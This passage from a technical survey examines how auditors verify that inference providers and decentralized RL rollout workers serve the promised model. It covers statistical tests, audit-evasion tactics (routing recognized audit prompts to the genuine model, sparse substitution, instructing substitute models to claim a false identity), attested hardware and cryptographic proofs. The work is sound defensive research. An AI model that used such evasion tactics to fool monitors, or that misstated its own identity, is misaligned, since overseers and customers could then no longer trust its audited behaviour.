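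A worker gains little by cheating less often. If the trainer checks 5% of rollouts and catches 90% of the cheated ones it checks, each cheated rollout has a 4.5% chance of being caught. On average, about 21 cheated rollouts will go undetected before the trainer catches one, whether the worker cheats on every rollout or on one in a hundred.

### How large a fine has to be

That risk deters a worker only if being caught costs more than cheating saves. Let $s$ be the saving from cheating, as a share of the pay for one rollout. Let $a$ be the share of rollouts that the trainer audits and $d$ the probability that an audit catches a cheated one. A worker that the trainer catches loses the pay for that rollout and also pays a fine $F$, measured in rollouts' pay. Cheating loses money on average if $ad(F+1) > s$, or

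$$F > \frac{s}{ad} - 1.$$

If cheating saves 40% of a rollout's pay, the trainer audits 5% of rollouts, and an audit catches 95% of cheating, the fine must exceed 0.4 / 0.0475 − 1, or about 7.4 times the pay for one rollout, to deter cheating. If the trainer audits only 1% of rollouts, the fine must exceed about 41 times that pay. Without a fine, the trainer would have to audit about 42% of rollouts.

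With a fine of 7.4 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest worker loses 0.4% of its pay on average. The calculation assumes that the trainer can collect the fine, so the trainer needs to hold a deposit or unpaid earnings at least that large. A smaller fine may be enough to deter a worker that dislikes risk, but the threat of losing future work may not deter one that expects to leave the network soon.

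### Testing many workers

A trainer who tests 1,000 honest workers at a false-positive rate of 5% will accuse about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the rate by the number of tests, giving 0.005% for each worker, so the chance of accusing even one honest worker stays below 5%. Because errors fall exponentially with the number of samples, lowering the rate 1,000-fold requires a much smaller increase in queries. In the example where 5% of honest answers look atypical and the provider substitutes on 10% of requests, the number of queries per worker rises from about 1,000 to about 2,600.

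Calibration is harder, because measuring a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.005% would take tens of thousands of honest batches. The trainer can instead test in two stages. The first flags 1% of honest workers, and the second retests flagged workers on new rollouts with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The combined rate is 0.005% only if the errors in the two stages are independent, and an honest worker with an unusual GPU is likely to fail both tests for the same reason.

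If an alarm only leads to a closer look, the trainer can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the workers' p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list and $m$ is the number of workers. It then flags that worker and everyone earlier in the list. With 1,000 workers, the threshold for the 20th-lowest p-value is 0.001. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged workers will be honest.

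### Stopping early

An auditor who checks the p-value after every answer and stops as soon as it drops below 5% will raise too many false alarms, as will one who repeats an uncorrected test every hour. Sequential tests correct for this and usually need fewer samples than tests with a fixed sample size.

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the auditor keeps a running total. In the example where 5% of an honest provider's answers and 7.5% of a dishonest provider's are atypical, each atypical answer adds $\ln(0.075/0.05)$, or 0.405, and each ordinary answer subtracts 0.027. The auditor flags the provider if the total reaches $\ln 19$, or 2.94, and passes it if the total falls to −2.94. Both error rates are then about 5%. The test takes about 520 answers on average to pass an honest provider and about 460 to flag a dishonest one, compared with 1,000 for the fixed test.

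Wald's test requires the auditor to specify the dishonest rate in advance, but a betting test doesn't. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on whether each answer will look atypical, at odds that would be fair if the provider were honest. Against an honest provider, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting continues, so reaching $20 justifies an alarm. The e-values in Stability Monitor work on the same principle.

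Zhang and colleagues tried both tests with Qwen3 8B as the promised model, 30% mixing and a limit of 200 queries. The betting test detected more than 99% of dishonest streams, after an average of 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest streams, while Wald's test wrongly flagged 2.4%. IRIS still sets the number of queries in advance so that customers know the price of an audit before ordering it.

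### Samples needed by method

The table collects results for methods from this and the previous sections. Strict AUC counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%. The rows that give token counts are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens drawn from many answers.

| Substitution | Method | Samples | Result and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model, every request | IRIS | 8 answers | AUC of 0.99 across 17 models, with eight random digits per answer |
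| Different model, every request | Relay test | 250 answers | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four promised models |
| Different model, 60% of requests | *AgentProv* | 1,000 requests | Detected GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o, but not at 50% |
| Different model, 30% of requests | IRIS | 80 answers | 85% average power on 218 of 272 combinations |
| Different model, 10% of requests | *API-TAIL* | 200 answers | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases, with a reference model and unknown sampling settings |
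| Small change since the baseline | Border inputs | 15 answers | AUC of 0.90 on nine altered models, with 250 baseline answers |
| Small change since the baseline | Log-probability tracking | 10 answers | AUC of 0.92 on five altered models |
| 4-bit weights, every request | Model Equality Testing | 250 answers | 12% to 100% power on six models, at a 5% false-positive rate |
| 4-bit weights, 0% to 100% of requests | Rank-Based Uniformity Test | 100 answers | 39% to 64% power, averaged over all shares, on three models |
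| 4-bit weights, every request | Token-DiFR | 1,000 tokens | Strict AUC of 1.00 with a shared seed |
| 4-bit weights, every request | Activation-DiFR | 4 tokens | Strict AUC of 1.00 with fingerprints from the provider |
| 8-bit weights, 20% of requests | Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts | About 5% power, no better than chance, on Llama models with 70 billion parameters |
| FP8 KV cache, every request | Question-by-question comparison | 29,000 questions | 80% power for a 0.3-point loss of accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B |
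| FP8 KV cache, every request | Token-DiFR | 10,000 tokens | Strict AUC of 1.00 with a shared seed |
| FP8 KV cache, every request | Activation-DiFR | 16 tokens | Strict AUC of 1.00 with fingerprints from the provider |

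## How providers evade audits and what stops them

Most of the detection rates so far are for providers that do nothing to avoid being caught. A provider that expects audits can handle requests that look like audits differently, substitute less often, or withhold data that a test needs. Some of these evasions cost the provider almost nothing, while others use up much of what it saves by cheating.

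### Prompts that the provider can recognize

A test with known prompts fails if the provider sends those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and note that the provider can also return the genuine model's log probabilities. Sending more of the same prompts doesn't help. Benchmarks and questions about the model's identity are the most vulnerable, but many cheap monitoring prompts are also easy to recognize, such as requests for 16 random bits, which few ordinary customers make.

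IRIS relies on requests for random bits, so a gateway (a service that passes requests on to other companies' models) could try to evade it by looking for those requests. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of rewording the request, for example as a series of coin tosses. A simple text classifier trained on obvious requests for random output still recognized three of the four. With eight answers, IRIS picked out the right one of six Qwen3 models at least 99% of the time under every wording, but it had to be trained on each wording separately. Its accuracy was only 50% to 75% after training on the original prompt alone.

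A gateway could instead try to detect audits from the answers, since a bare string of zeros and ones is unusual. On five commercial models, such a filter flagged 78% to 100% of the answers to the plain prompt and to three disguised versions. It flagged none when the prompt asked for the bits inside a line of a device log, and eight answers were still enough for IRIS to tell the five models apart.

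An auditor can get past fixed filters by changing how the probe is disguised. Zhang and colleagues think the main open threat is a gateway that can identify the purpose of a request however the auditor phrases it. They suggest adding the probe to a real task by asking the model to begin its normal answer with a short random string, but they report no test of this.

The Rank-Based Uniformity Test uses prompts that look like normal traffic, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider familiar with the test could send the genuine model only the prompts for which a substitute's answers would look atypical.

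An auditor can avoid using recognizable prompts by choosing which answers to check after the provider has responded. The customer saves its normal traffic, picks some answers at random, and replays them through a reference model. The check becomes much more sensitive if the provider logs the sampling seeds, as Karvonen and colleagues propose. The answers should come from real customers' accounts, because a provider that knows which account belongs to an auditor can evade the audit without recognizing the prompts.

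### Averages over many answers

A provider can weaken every test that pools answers by using the substitute model for only some requests. Model Equality Testing always detected 8-bit weights in Llama 3.1 70B when they produced every answer, but in Cai and colleagues' experiments it did no better than chance on models of that size when the substitute produced 20% of the answers.

Zhu and colleagues report their test's power averaged over all substituted shares from 0% to 100%, which is hard to interpret directly. If the power instead jumped from 5% to 100% at a single share, their average of 0.64 for 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B would put the jump at 38%, and their average of 0.39 for 4-bit Gemma 2 9B would put it at 64%. Power actually rises gradually, so these figures only roughly indicate how much substitution can go undetected. Larger changes are harder to hide. When the provider secretly added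 instructions meant to disable a model's safety training, the averages were 0.86 to 0.90, equivalent to a jump at 11% to 15%.

IRIS is also less likely to detect substitution when a provider sends only a small share of requests to another model. With 80 queries, it detected a 5% share only 11% of the time, even with the hardest pairs of models excluded. In a larger collection of 45 models, it still couldn't distinguish several pairs of leading models at shares of 5% to 10% after 256 queries. Using several substitutes instead of one doesn't help the provider much, because every substitute's atypical answers add to the same count.

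Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could substitute less often whenever the pattern of requests suggests an audit. This weakens activation fingerprints the least, because they can judge each answer separately, but they require the provider's help. Without that help, the auditor needs more queries, and the result applies only to the kind of traffic sampled.

### Habits and reported probabilities

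Fingerprint tests identify a model by patterns in its output, so they fail if a substitute produces the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that a weaker model can be trained to pass some of these tests. The provider pays for this training once, so it doesn't add to the cost of each answer. An auditor can make the training less useful by combining tests that measure unrelated things and keeping some prompts secret. Passing a seed-based replay is harder, since the substitute would have to produce the same token as the promised model at almost every position.

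A simpler form of imitation is to instruct the substitute model to give the advertised model's name when asked what it is. Cai and colleagues instructed Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to say that they were Llama, made by Meta. Most of the answers followed the instruction, but some contradicted it.

Log probabilities are harder to fake than a model name, but a provider can stop reporting them. Several companies removed or restricted a related feature after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full list of token scores. Protecting a closed model is a legitimate reason to withhold log probabilities, so an auditor can't treat their absence as evidence of cheating. A customer with enough bargaining power can require them in the contract.

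### Which evasions still save money

The cost of evasion depends on whether the provider has to run the genuine model. Suppose a provider has enough traffic for 50 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits, each copy needs at least eleven 80 GB GPUs for its weights, while a 70-billion-parameter substitute needs two. If a copy of either model handles the same amount of traffic, the provider's options are:

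| What the provider runs | GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The promised model for every request | 550 | None |
| The substitute for 10% of requests | 505 | 8% |
| The substitute for 30% of requests | 415 | 25% |
| The substitute for everything except recognized audits, with one genuine copy in reserve | 111 | 80% |
| The substitute for every request | 100 | 82% |

A provider that sends few enough requests to a cheaper model to escape most tests gives up most of the saving, while one that recognizes audits and uses the advertised model only for them keeps almost all of it. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore probably make its prompts harder to recognize before trying to detect very low rates of mixing.

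A small provider with only enough traffic for one copy of the model, however, needs 13 GPUs to keep the genuine model in reserve, two more than honest service takes. A reseller has no GPUs to pay for and can buy an answer from the genuine model whenever it recognizes an audit.

A provider can hide the temperature, withhold log probabilities or give the model a false name at no cost. Retuning the temperature is also free, and it evades a check based on average cross-entropy but not a seed-based replay.

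Other evasions are not worthwhile because the provider has to run the promised model anyway. It generally needs that model's logits to return the token the model would have picked with a given seed. It must also run the model over every answer if it has to send matching log probabilities or activations for each one, although a prefill pass takes less compute than generating the text.

### Attested hardware

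Attested hardware checks which software is running instead of looking for signs of substitution in the output. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects its code and data even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA has offered this on its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The check works in four steps:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads.
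2. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published hash of the approved software.
4. The customer sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

The signed report proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software. To show which model is running, that software must also check the hash of the weights. The answers must be tied to the report too, or a provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another. With these checks in place, a provider can no longer cheat by recognizing audits or mixing in answers from another model, because the approved software has no code for sending requests to one.

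Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Total tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Total tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They consider the last row the most important, since providers charge by the token and serve many customers at once. But sending 64 requests instead of one raised the unprotected server's output only about eightfold. If something other than the GPU limited the speed, the test may understate the overhead on a busy server. The test also used a small model on a single GPU, so it doesn't measure the overhead of protecting traffic between the multiple GPUs that a large model needs.

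The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word, and assume that nobody has broken the isolation or stolen a signing key. Someone also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash, so Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software needs to be open source. The weights can stay secret, but then a matching hash shows only that the provider is running the file the model's developer named, and outsiders can't check what that file contains.

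### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof doesn't require special hardware. The model's developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes their values. The provider then computes a proof that these weights produce a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without running the model.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing because an error in a large calculation shows up at almost any random point. Suppose the provider claims that

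$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 12. To check the product, the auditor multiplies both sides by a random vector, such as (5, 7). The right side gives (62, 141). On the left, the second matrix turns (5, 7) into (10, 26), and the first turns that into (62, 134). The results differ, so the claimed product is wrong. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying them. Proof systems use a more elaborate version in which the auditor doesn't need the matrices either.

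Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2024, zkLLM could prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran zkLLM's public code with Llama 2 7B on one consumer GPU. Proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds.

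*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs for larger models that are 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM's per parameter and token. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. The proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops, so the provider can't cut an answer short without failing the check.

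A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Each proof is between 106 and 477 MiB, and checking it takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. Proving every answer is impractical, but proving a sample for an audit may be affordable. If the provider has to prove one answer in 1,000, chosen after delivery, the proofs add 4% to 5% to its computation. A provider that can't produce a requested proof fails the audit.

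Sable also changes the model. Its proof needs exact integer arithmetic, so the provider has to serve an integer version with 8-bit weights. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the BF16 model at only 86.3% of positions. The effect on benchmark scores was smaller, with the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.7 points of their BF16 versions on MMLU and GSM8K. A provider that used Sable would therefore break a BF16 specification, so the specification would have to name the integer version instead.

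Sable suits only open-weight models because its proofs don't hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a client could recover all of them from about 19,000 proofs. The client must also see every input token, including any system prompt. The remaining loophole is that a provider can refuse to answer until the client's random number leads to an outcome it likes, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

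Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove inference by Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are about 19 MB per request. It also uses an integer version of the model. By default, each proof checks only the single most likely token after a given text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or whether the provider cut the answer short.

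*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove that an answer came from a particular closed model without changing how the provider serves it. The method supports BF16, FP8 and 4-bit formats and ordinary random sampling, and it keeps the weights and hidden prompts secret. But proving an inference by Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, almost five times as long as Sable took for a model about 50 times larger. Song has also not finished proving mathematically that the version used for this measurement reveals nothing secret.

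### Committing first and checking a sample

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cost by checking only a small random part of the computation. The provider has to fix its account of the whole computation before it learns which part the auditor will check:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The provider runs the model and commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. This is a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes every value, and the provider can later reveal any value along with a short proof that it belongs to the tree.
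3. The auditor picks a random output value. The provider reveals that value, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The auditor recomputes the value, picks one of the activations that fed into it, and repeats the check one layer earlier, until it reaches the prompt.

For example, if a layer only adds its weighted inputs, inputs of 1.0 and 2.0 with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 give 1.0. If the provider committed to 1.3, the check fails. Following a path back to the prompt works better than checking scattered values, because the activations of similar models differ little in the early layers. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and found that their activations differed by an average of 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last.

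Committing to the activations of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times faster than producing a zkLLM proof on the same machine. Checking took 12 milliseconds. But the data for one path was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for a zkLLM proof.

In exchange, the guarantee is much weaker. The theory covers only a provider that runs a clearly different model and commits to that model's real activations. A provider could instead invent activations that fit the published weights. The researchers tried to forge such activations with an optimization program and checked about 3.5 million paths. A perfect forgery would have a gap of zero, but the average gap along a path never fell below 0.37.

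That result covers only the attacks they tried. If a provider could confine its changes to one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that value. The auditor would then need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues say that detection rates for language models could be very low against such attacks. They leave full protection as an open problem and quantized models to future work. Machines running the correct model round differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches, and a carefully quantized copy might stay within that tolerance.

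If two providers run the same request and at least one is honest, an auditor can determine which is right when their answers differ. Each provider commits to its sequence of intermediate results. The auditor compares the results halfway through, then searches the first half if they differ and the second half if they match. Repeating this finds the first step where the providers disagree, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and the auditor recomputes only that step. The method requires honest machines to produce exactly the same results, which ordinary inference software doesn't guarantee.

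### Guarantees, costs and cooperation

| Check | What a pass establishes | Measured cost | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of returned text | The sampled answers fit the promised model, within the test's power | One prefill pass by the auditor | Nothing, though sharing seeds makes it far more sensitive |
| Attested hardware | Approved software and weights produced the answer, if the chip is secure | 3% of throughput on a busy server, 16% more delay | Use suitable GPUs and software that outsiders can inspect |
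| Sampled activations | The provider probably didn't run a clearly different model | 5.8 ms and 3.4 MB per check | Commit to the activations and keep them until the check |
| Sable | The integer model produced every token | 41 to 50 times the computation, and at least 106 MiB | Serve the integer model and compute proofs |

Of the three methods that go beyond replay, attested hardware is the closest to practical use for large commercial services. Sable gives the strongest guarantee and doesn't require trust in a chip maker, but its computational overhead limits it to occasional checks on open models. Checking sampled activations takes little computation, but nobody has shown that it can detect the 8-bit copies that are hardest to catch from text.

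All three need the provider to change its systems. Cai and colleagues say the main obstacle to attested hardware is getting providers to adopt it, and a provider that profits from substitution has little reason to install it voluntarily. A large customer can require it by contract. Other customers can choose a provider that offers it or rely on statistical tests.

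## Checking rollout workers in decentralized reinforcement learning

A trainer who pays strangers for rollouts can require them to cooperate with checks that a commercial provider may refuse. The trainer owns the weights, chooses the software, assigns the prompts and sees every returned token. But the promised model changes with each update, so a checkpoint that was correct a few minutes ago can now count as a substitute. In grail-v0, the training network that Templar Research built on the GRAIL protocol, the model updates about every six minutes.

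Workers also have a strong incentive to produce rollouts quickly, because the network pays them by volume. One A100 GPU running grail-v0's standard software produces about 128 rollouts in six minutes, while the busiest worker produced more than 7,000. Validators can't treat such high output as evidence of cheating, since the worker may have many GPUs or better software.

The payment rule further increases the reward for speed, because a worker's weight in the payout is proportional to the fourth power of its share of the rollouts. Templar Research chose this rule to stop workers from splitting into several identities. A worker that split into two equal identities would earn only 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one-eighth, as much. But the rule also rewards secret quantization. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8-bit formats sped up generation by up to 44%. A small worker that secretly gained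 44% in speed would earn about 1.44⁴, or 4.3, times as much.

### Why it matters which model wrote the rollouts

In REINFORCE, the simplest training method of this kind, the trainer raises the probability of every token in a rewarded answer. Suppose tokens A and B lead to equally good answers, and the current model picks each half the time. Over 100 rollouts, the 50 pushes toward A and the 50 toward B cancel out. If a worker's quantized copy instead picks A 60 times and B 40 times, the trainer pushes the model toward A on balance, although A is no better. The trainer then sends the updated model back to the workers, so the error can build up.

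The usual correction is to weight each token by an importance ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{worker}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $a$ is the token, $s$ is the text before it, and each $\pi$ is the probability that one side's model assigns to that token. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and B gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Both 60 × 0.83 and 40 × 1.25 come to 50, so the pushes cancel again.

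This correction works only if the trainer has the worker's real probabilities. A worker that secretly generates text with a 4-bit copy can then run the finished text through the promised model and report that model's probabilities instead. Every ratio is then 1, so the trainer makes no correction.

For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found the log probabilities from vLLM too numerically unstable to use, so the trainer computed its own. This prevents workers from falsifying the probability ratio, since the trainer computes it alone. However, the trainer then treats every rollout as if its own model had written it, so it doesn't correct for quantization.

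Even accurate ratios can be extreme. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *QaRL* that quantized models tend to write repetitive or garbled tokens late in long answers. These tokens have low probabilities, so a small difference between two models produces a large ratio. A difference of 0.03 gives a ratio of 1.04 if the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.77, but 2.5 if they are 0.05 and 0.02. Qiu and colleagues therefore cap each ratio at 2.

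Weighting single tokens also doesn't correct for the text that came before them. Once a quantized model has written something unusual, every later token depends on it. To correct for this, the trainer would have to multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer. A few answers would then outweigh all the rest, because even 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000.

### Training on 8-bit and 4-bit rollouts

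*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested a common setup in which the trainer works in BF16 and an FP8 copy of the model generates the rollouts. It compared this setup with BF16 throughout and with the paper's own method, which uses the same FP8 rounding in the trainer's forward pass as in the rollouts. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. The runs in the first five rows used easier mathematics problems than those in the last row.

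| Model and maximum answer length | BF16 throughout | FP8 rollouts, BF16 trainer | FP8 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8,000 tokens | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B Base, 8,000 tokens | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16,000 tokens | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 8B Base, 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
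| Qwen3 8B Base, 16,000 tokens, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

With mismatched precision, two of the six runs failed and the other four lost 2.9 to 10.3 points. With FP8 for both training and rollouts, no run fell more than 3 points below BF16. Xi and colleagues attribute the problem to small errors that accumulate over long answers. In a separate test, FP8 rollouts didn't reduce accuracy with answers of up to 4,000 tokens, but accuracy collapsed after 20 training steps when answers could reach 16,000. The results in the table don't all fit this pattern, since Qwen2.5 7B failed at the shorter length and converged at the longer one.

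Qiu and colleagues got better results by applying the importance ratio. A Qwen3 8B model trained on FP8 rollouts performed about as well as the BF16 run with this correction, but lost accuracy without it. The correction was not enough for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Training appeared stable for hundreds of steps, but near step 700 the gap between the trainer's and the rollout engine's probabilities rose sharply and accuracy dropped, so a test of only a few hundred steps could have missed the problem. Qiu and colleagues attribute the crash to the trainer and the rollout engine sending tokens to different experts. A run that used FP8 in both did not crash.

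Rollouts at 4 bits damage training sooner. *QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 25-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on rollouts that used 4-bit weights and activations. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the final average score was 51.4%, compared with 73.2% for BF16. Rounding the activations caused most of the damage. Rollouts with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations stayed much closer to the trainer's probabilities, while those with 16-bit weights and 4-bit activations were almost as bad as the full 4-bit version.

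Zhuge and colleagues recovered a score of 72.9% by rounding the trainer's weights the same way as the rollout engine's and partly correcting the activations during generation. Their 4-bit rollouts were still 16% faster than 8-bit ones. Gu and colleagues report a similar recovery on mathematics for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 45.7 with quantized rollouts, 51.2 after they aligned the trainer, and 52.1 in BF16.

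These fixes require the trainer to know exactly how the worker rounds. If a worker quantizes in secret, the trainer can't apply them and gets the uncorrected results. In these experiments the quantized model generated all the rollouts, so a few dishonest workers among many honest ones would presumably do less damage.

### How much mismatch training can tolerate

The number of bits turns out to be a poor measure of harm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, a study from November, instead measured how far the rollout engine's probabilities were from the trainer's:

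$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\ln q(y_t) - \ln p(y_t)\right].$$

Here $q(y_t)$ is the probability the rollout engine assigned to the $t$-th token, and $p(y_t)$ is the probability the trainer assigned to it. A mismatch of 0.1 means the engine typically assigned its chosen tokens probabilities about 10% higher than the trainer did.

The researchers mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its own answers while a fixed teacher model scores every token. For comparison, they also ran REINFORCE and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 both use versions of GRPO. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter student after 200 steps.

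| Rollout engine | Mismatch | Distillation | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BF16 | 0.0008 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| BF16, weights up to eight versions old | 0.0028 | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| FP8, first and last layers in BF16 | About 0.01 | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| 4-bit, first layer's KV cache in BF16 | About 0.05 | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.097 | Passed | Failed | Failed |
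| Stronger noise | 0.39 | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| FP8 in every layer | 0.56 to 0.68 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Distillation still worked at a mismatch of 0.184, more than 200 times the standard engine's. One reason is that its updates shrink to zero as the student approaches the teacher, whichever engine generated the answers. The two reinforcement learning methods have no such fixed target and failed at much smaller mismatches. REINFORCE lost 63 points of accuracy with FP8 rollouts, although distillation still worked with them. Yu and colleagues caution that neither reinforcement learning method measurably improved accuracy even with the standard engine, so these runs show when training fails but not how much a smaller mismatch reduces learning.

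How much mismatch an 8-bit format causes depends on the model and on which layers use it. In the 7-billion-parameter student, an FP8 KV cache caused a mismatch of 0.52. Keeping only the first layer's cache in BF16 reduced it to 0.0037, because that layer holds unusually large values. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a mismatch of only about 0.01 with FP8 in every layer. A specification that allows "8-bit rollouts" without further detail would therefore permit useless data as well as good data, so it needs to name the format for each part of the model.

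Yu and colleagues also offer a way to choose which formats to allow. A candidate engine answers 16 problems twice, and the standard engine scores the same tokens. Checking six setups took 24 minutes on one GPU, while a full training run took about six hours on eight. The check correctly predicted the outcome of all eight runs for which the researchers had fixed a decision in advance, though none of those was a close call. The acceptable mismatch has to be set from test runs with the same model, because a smaller student in the study degraded far more than the 7-billion-parameter one at a similar mismatch.

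Some trainers choose low precision openly. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi used 14 Apple computers in four countries to generate 8-bit rollouts for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, while one data-centre GPU trained it in BF16. To keep training stable, he limited how old the weights could be and restricted updates from tokens on which the 8-bit and BF16 versions' outputs differed too much. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 29% to 63%. A validator for this system has to detect undeclared precision, such as a worker secretly using 4 bits instead of the specified 8.

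### Old checkpoints

A worker may also keep using an old checkpoint to avoid a download and spend the time generating rollouts instead. In the INTELLECT-2 run, sending each 62 GB checkpoint to the workers took 14 minutes on average.

Skipping one version of the weights does little harm. INTELLECT-2's trainer was designed to use rollouts from weights at least two training steps old, because downloading new weights took so long. In a test with a much smaller model, rewards rose just as fast with rollouts four steps old as with fresh ones. Some of grail-v0's rollouts were up to eight steps old, and training still progressed as fast as in a run that used fresh ones.

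Old checkpoints are also hard to distinguish from new ones. Training changes each weight so little that most changes disappear in BF16 rounding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, about 99% of BF16 weights are identical from one step to the next, and more than 98% are identical after eight steps. FP8 rounding changes nearly every weight. Yu and colleagues found that weights up to eight versions old caused less mismatch than the mildest FP8 setup. An activation fingerprint that tolerates ordinary GPU differences therefore probably can't distinguish consecutive checkpoints. Neither network has published a detection rate for old checkpoints.

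As a worker falls further behind, it should do more harm and become easier to detect. A validator can therefore ignore a delay of one or two versions and concentrate on workers who never update. It could estimate a worker's delay by replaying some of the worker's rollouts through several recent checkpoints and finding which fits best, although it would need many tokens to tell neighbouring versions apart because they differ so little.

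INTELLECT-2 relied mainly on administrative rules, which don't prove which weights a worker used. A server told workers which training step needed rollouts. The download servers kept only the last five checkpoints, and the trainer usually rejected rollouts from older ones. The software also chose each worker's problems using a seed based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of files the worker had already submitted, so workers couldn't resubmit earlier answers.

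A simpler remedy is to make the download so small that workers save almost nothing by skipping an update. The same study of weight updates describes PULSESync, which sends workers only the BF16 values that changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduces a 14 GB download to about 140 MB, and the worker reconstructs the new checkpoint exactly.

### INTELLECT-2's checks

INTELLECT-2's workers created TOPLOC fingerprints while generating text. Their software saved the final hidden states every 32 tokens and processed them on the CPU while the GPU continued working. This slowed generation by only about 1%. Validators usually finished checking a random sample of each worker's files within a minute. If a file was rejected, the worker was penalized and removed from the network.

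The fingerprint doesn't show whether the worker stopped an answer early to save time. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to finish with the model's end token. In the second case, the promised model had to give the end token a probability above 0.1. This catches a worker who cuts off an answer mid-sentence, where the end token's probability might be one in a million.

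The rule can reject honest answers and accept dishonest ones. If the end token has a probability of 5% at some point, an honest worker will stop there one time in 20, and the validator will reject the answer. If the probability is 15%, an honest worker would usually continue, but a dishonest one can stop every time and pass. A dishonest worker could also abandon any answer that runs long and start again, since each answer it submits would look normal. A validator would need to fix the sampling seed to prevent either trick.

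INTELLECT-2's workers also scored their own answers, for example by running tests on the code the model wrote. The validators checked that the reported rewards were within set limits, but this check wouldn't reveal a wrong answer marked as correct. In grail-v0, the validators recompute the rewards.

### grail-v0's checks

grail-v0 works in six-minute windows. If the trainer publishes a checkpoint at the end of window 9, workers use it to generate rollouts in window 10. In window 11, validators check a sample of those rollouts while the trainer is already learning from them. Nobody has to wait, but a dishonest worker can influence one window of training before the validators catch it.

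Templar Research limits this risk by taking rollouts only from workers with a good record. It argues that one bad window does little damage, and reports that delayed validation did not destabilize its experiments. A worker could still build up a good record and then cheat.

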